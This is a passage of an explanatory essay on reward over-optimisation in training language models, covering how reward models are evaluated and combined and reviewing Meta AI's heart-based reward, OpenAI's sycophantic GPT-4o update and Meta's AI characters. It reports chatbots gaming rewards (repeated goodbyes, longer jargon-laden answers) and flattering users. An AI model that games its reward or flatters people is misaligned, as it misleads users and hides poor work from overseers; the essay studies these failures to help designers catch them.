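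Independent normal errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much extra data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(ln M) rises by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so the result still needs testing on policies trained on the proxy.

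The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds much the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on choices.

Over-optimisation isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy does no harm if it overstates every answer's value by the same amount, like a bias that raises the ratings of all 20 messages equally.

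Experiments with a gold model also leave out the gap between people's judgements and what the designers want. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which training on human preferences raised human evaluators' perception of performance by 9.4 points, while true performance fell by 1.8.

### Why accuracy on held-out judgements is not enough

Designers would like to reject a bad reward model before training a policy on it. They usually check its *accuracy*, the share of new pairs of answers on which it agrees with people about which is better. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well such checks predict the quality of the trained policy. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on the choices of a different reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes.

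Five copies scored higher than the original model and four scored slightly lower. The best led the original by 38 points, which on the site's scale means beating it in about 55% of comparisons. A larger reward model didn't always produce a higher-scoring copy. A copy trained with the 7-billion-parameter version of one reward model scored 1204, while one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

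Accuracy on human preferences best predicted a copy's score, with a correlation of about 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the test Wang and colleagues used to compare ratings with choices, correlated negatively with the results. Reward models' performance in their weakest categories tended to predict the outcome better than their average performance, probably because training can exploit any weak area.

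The 0.77 estimate is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures, so the best one probably looks better than it is. The human preferences used to measure accuracy came from Chatbot Arena too, which may have made that measure look better.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one reason why accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of the answers it is likely to give. If a reward model scores two likely answers 0.81 and 0.80, the policy learns little from them, even if the order is right. The researchers compressed the scores of their ground-truth reward model without changing their order. The resulting model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more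 slowly than models that ranked at most 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, gains from an inaccurate reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse.

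The best reward model also depended on which language model it was training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) supports this, finding that even top-scoring reward models often failed to help when the policy came from a different starting model. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on its test led to similarly good policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) scores reward models in a way that gives less weight to mistakes that do little harm in training. This score usually predicts the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

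### Testing a reward by training on it

Because accuracy is an unreliable guide, designers have to train policies at several optimisation strengths and measure the results. With a language model, they can vary the KL penalty or save checkpoints during training. In the messaging programme, one arm could receive messages chosen at random from all 20, another from the ten with the highest reward, another from the top three, and the last only the top message.

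Testing a reward at only one level of optimisation can be badly misleading. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained a model with a reward based only on response length. The score from a gold reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study that found rewarding length worked well had trained for at most 400 steps.

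Testing whether a reward fails under optimisation requires an outcome that the policy doesn't train on. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, at step 476, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Checking accuracy in the first tenth of training was enough to reveal the problem.

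Designers should also read samples, because an average score can hide odd behaviour. One policy in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) had a high gold score, but 94% of its answers began with the same line. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

The designers should set a stopping rule before they see the results. With 400 people in each arm, the difference in wellbeing between two arms has a standard error of 0.07 SD, so the arm with the highest average may have come first by chance. A cautious rule would be to use the weakest optimisation whose result is within one standard error of the best. More feedback can justify optimising a little harder. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the safe KL divergence grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling M raises it by only about 0.7.

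The designers then need to repeat the comparison whenever the policy has changed substantially. In a simple simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model quickly became less accurate as the policy moved away from its starting point. Three rounds of retraining it to be accurate near the current policy brought the policy close to the best possible. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation in language models but didn't eliminate it, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

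For the messaging programme, another round would mean collecting new ratings and wellbeing scores from people who receive the new policy's messages. Sending some messages at random would show whether the link between ratings and wellbeing still holds.

### Combining signals

Designers can also make a reward harder to exploit by using more than one signal. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse a recommender system that ranks two items, one of which the user would value more on reflection. A signal is *value-faithful* if it tends to be higher for the better item. The weights that give the better item the best chance of ranking first are proportional to

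value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose the more helpful of two messages scores 0.1 higher on predicted thumbs-up, with an error variance of 0.01 for each prediction. It scores 0.3 higher on predicted exercise completion, with an error variance of 0.09. If the errors are independent, the formula gives thumbs-up three times the weight of completion:

| Weight on thumbs-up | Weight on completed exercises | Chance that the better message ranks first |
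|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 76% |
| 0% | 100% | 76% |
| 25% (by value-faithfulness alone) | 75% | 78% |
| 75% (by the formula) | 25% | 84% |

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on data about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. The formula's weights selected links with more value to users and less misinformation than Facebook's weights or weights based on value-faithfulness alone. But the test defined value by how closely each reaction correlated with "love" reactions, and it reranked past data instead of showing people new feeds.

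Their model also includes ease of gaming, because publishers can attract clicks or likes without improving their content. Two competing publishers put the same effort into gaming, so the effects cancel out and the best weights for users stay the same. Favouring signals that are hard to manipulate still reduces the effort publishers waste. A chatbot or messaging policy has no competitor to cancel out its gaming, so its designers have a stronger reason to give easily gamed signals less weight.

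A weighted sum lets a gain on one signal make up for a loss on another. Suppose message A has an average rating of 4.5 and severely distresses 3% of people, while B has a rating of 4.0 and distresses 0.5%. If the reward is the rating minus 0.1 for each percentage point of distress, A scores 4.2 and B scores 3.95. A *constraint* that no message may distress more than 1% of people would rule A out however high its rating. Zhu and colleagues used Ash's sycophancy checks as constraints. But someone has to choose the limit, and a policy trained to raise ratings will tend to favour messages whose distress goes unreported.

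Kim and Seo multiplied signals so that a very low score on one pulls the whole reward down, and in their experiments this worked better than adding them. When they multiplied length by measures of relevance and non-repetition, the gold score rose much more reliably than with length alone.

The remaining option is to keep one signal out of the reward and use it only as an *audit*. The policy then can't learn from that signal, but training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting its errors. For the messaging programme, the wellbeing questionnaire is the obvious choice. It arrives too late to reward individual messages, and a funny title is less likely to distort it than to distort a rating. The designers should still use it sparingly. If they train 50 policies and keep the one with the best wellbeing score, they are optimising that score too, and the winner's curse applies.

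## What happened when chatbots were trained on user signals?

Companies seldom publish how they turn users' reactions into a reward, but Meta and OpenAI have described three cases in some detail. In all three, the company ran a randomised test of the trained chatbot on real users, but the published results don't show whether those users ended up better off.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, wanted to train Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot, on its users' reactions. They looked for a signal with enough data, an obvious meaning and a link to long-term satisfaction. For the last of these they used retention, which they defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A regression then predicted retention from the share of first-day messages that got each reaction, adjusting for things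 such as how many prompts the user had sent:

| Reaction on the first day | Change in the odds of retention for each extra 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | × 0.93 |

The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If half of users stay, multiplying the odds by 1.08 raises that share to 52%. The team chose hearts because they had the largest positive figure and because it had noticed that hearts tended to follow encouraging answers.

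This is a correlation across people, and it could arise because people who like the chatbot on the first day both give more hearts and come back. The figures also don't show that hearts predict retention better than thumbs up, because a 10-point difference may be common for one reaction and rare for the other. For example, if users typically differ by 10 points in how often they give hearts and by 20 points in how often they give thumbs up, the typical difference goes with 1.08 times the odds of retention for hearts and 1.05² = 1.10 times for thumbs up.

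Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which answers would get one. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the conversation rather than judging the answer, since hearts are concentrated in chats for companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a chat.

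Han and colleagues checked whether a model can learn to rank answers to the same prompt from reactions to unrelated answers. They took a public set of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and trained on the rest. Accuracy fell by only 3%. But discarding at random makes good and bad labels equally common for every kind of prompt, which isn't true of live reactions.

The live check was more convincing. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. Even with only ten versions, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99. However, none of the ten had been trained on hearts, and the result shows only that the score predicts hearts.

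The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The A/B test randomly assigned users to a version and covered at least a million prompts per arm:

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, compared with no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
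| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and that calculation treats every prompt as independent. If repeated reactions from the same people raised the variance by a fifth, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant.

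Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages mean little for Bradley–Terry scores, so preference rates are more informative. A gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%.

The goodbyes were a reward hack. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because people like to end a pleasant chat by giving one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

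Goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts, however. If they earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% lifts the overall rate by only about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want that tone. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to improve.

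The test measured how many hearts a chatbot earned after it was trained to earn them. The results don't include retention, which was the reason for choosing hearts. The extra hearts could not have improved retention much. Even if the regression described cause and effect and applied to each answer, a rise in the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would multiply the odds of retention by only about 1.0002. Any larger effect on retention would have to come from the cheerful tone or the missing follow-up questions, and it could be positive or negative.

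### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reasoned that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The post doesn't describe any check on how closely these ratings track a longer-term outcome.

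GPT-4o had already learned from another user signal, which ChatGPT collected by showing people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recording which one they chose. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that a shift towards user feedback had produced a large rise in daily users. It adds that early versions trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the signals because users liked the model, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

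For the April update, OpenAI chose the few candidates, out of many, that scored best for intelligence and safety, then compared them in A/B tests. The company's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so the thumbs ratings counted in both training and testing, much as hearts had at Meta. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

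The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. So the company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results everywhere else, and it released HH.

Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, 28 April.

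OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main reward, and each of two changes to training adds 0.15 to the flattering answer's score. The plain answer still wins by 0.05 with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 with both, so testing the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

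A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help only if the company measured something other than whether people come back, because users had also been more likely to return to HH each day. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people likewise rated a flattering chatbot more highly and expected to use it again.

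User feedback does not account for all of the flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open language models, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, the model was at least 92% as sycophantic before training on preferences as afterwards. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had learned to flatter mostly from ordinary text and from examples of good answers.

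The thumbs data could still have contributed to the problem in April. The open models learned from prepared preference datasets, not from live users, and the April problem was that one version of GPT-4o flattered people more than the version before it. But the study does suggest that a lot of flattery remains after a bad reward is removed. That fits what happened after the rollback, when OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among the overly sycophantic updates.

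### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would take hands-on testing more seriously. It also added tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

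A score used in training is no longer an independent check on the model, so outside evidence is useful. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

Some users disliked the change and said they had lost a friend. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) was still reporting on people who begged Altman to keep GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT messaged staff in October 2025 to say that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the earlier approach.

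### Meta's AI characters

Meta also runs a service where people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind it, eight of which Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

The team trained models to predict several user reactions, such as a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes. Two of these predictions agreed well with annotators' preferences in a small study, but the team concluded that none was safe as a direct reward. It found four biases:

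| Source of bias | What users do | What training could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | They ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Conversation endings | They give a thumbs up while saying thanks or good night | Flattery and farewells |
| Type of use | They react more positively in some activities than in others | A reward model that scores the activity, not the answer |
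| Earlier turns | They are already pleased or annoyed before the latest answer | A reward model that scores the user's mood |

Meta AI's goodbyes illustrate the bias from endings, and its lack of follow-up questions fits the bias from delay. For the characters, the team used annotators' choices between two answers as the main reward. It used predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training, where those predictions could do less damage.

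A company can decide what annotators see and filter their judgements, but their choices were still a noisy signal. Training a reward model on them raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed, but barely improved it on single annotators' choices. The reward model also favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi until the team collected extra comparisons to correct it.

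The reward model also went out of date quickly. It picked the better answer only 50–55% of the time, little better than chance, on live chats that annotators judged after its training data ended. The team therefore collected new judgements and retrained it in every cycle.

Some unwanted habits did not come from the reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

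Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test. *Breadth* is roughly how regularly people used the characters, and *depth* is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. The last two columns show how often each of two reward models scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's. One was trained on users' conversations and the other on chats inside the company.

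| Version | Breadth (95% interval) | Depth (95% interval) | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52% | 50% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 54% | 59% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 64% | 66% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 67% | 64% |
| V12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 71% | 44% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 59% | 57% |
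| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68% | 57% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 56% | 50% |

V12 is a case of over-optimisation in a live product. It had the highest win rate on user chats of any version, and people used it less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but V14 reached 68% and had the largest gain in breadth of all. The disagreement between the two reward models sets V12 apart and looks like a better warning sign than the win rate, although one failure is weak evidence for any rule.

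The paper reports that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures. Its detailed results show six, because V8's breadth fell slightly, and only four versions had gains on both measures that clearly exceed chance. Some of the gains also came from changes other than the reward. V9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%.

Depth leaves out people who stop using the characters, so it can rise simply because a version drives light users away. This is probably not the main explanation for the large gains in depth in V11, V13 and V14, because breadth also rose in those versions.

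Some changes may well have helped users. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, as judged by a language model. But because engagement was the goal, the A/B tests can't show whether spending more time with an AI character made anyone's life better.

### What a separate outcome could have revealed

Of the three, only the character tests could easily have revealed a fault in the reward. Meta trained the character models on annotators' preferences but used the A/B test to measure what users did, which is how it discovered that V12 had failed. This is sound practice if the target is engagement over a week. Meta AI's test was unlikely to reveal a fault in hearts, and OpenAI's test had the same weakness with thumbs.

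All three tests already assigned users at random, so the extra cost would have been mainly that of measuring something else. The rule of 16 × variance / effect² gives an idea of the numbers (the starting rates for retention and sycophancy are assumptions):

| Chatbot | Separate outcome | Change to detect | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Retention in days 8 to 14 | From 50% to 51% | 40,000 users |
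| GPT-4o | Sycophantic answers, one from each of a random sample of users | From 5% to 10% | 440 answers |
| AI characters | Wellbeing after a month | 0.05 SD | 6,400 users |

Meta AI came closest to a proper comparison of rewards, since its three arms differed only in the weight on hearts. Following the same users for two weeks would have shown whether training on hearts helped or hurt retention, and Meta AI could also have briefly surveyed them on whether the chatbot had been useful. OpenAI's test compared whole versions, so even with a better outcome measure it could have shown that HH was worse, but not that the thumbs reward was the cause. To show that, OpenAI would have needed another arm with the same update minus the thumbs reward.

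Counting sycophantic answers requires only 440 answers per arm, a tiny sample by OpenAI's standards, but someone must first think to count them. A broader outcome such as wellbeing can reveal problems that nobody has identified, but the test takes longer. OpenAI had shown that such a test was feasible when it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024 on a month-long study of the mental and social wellbeing of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users fared worst, but this is again a correlation across people, and lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

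A month of follow-up on the characters would have tested whether engagement and wellbeing are correlated at all. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a reason to doubt that they are, because people found the friendship-seeking chatbots more engaging but were no better off emotionally after four weeks.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Suppose an update doubled that share, and each additional person's wellbeing fell by 2 SD. Average wellbeing would drop by 0.0014 SD, and a test would need about 8 million people per arm to detect the drop. A test that counted severe cases directly would need about 34,000 people per arm.
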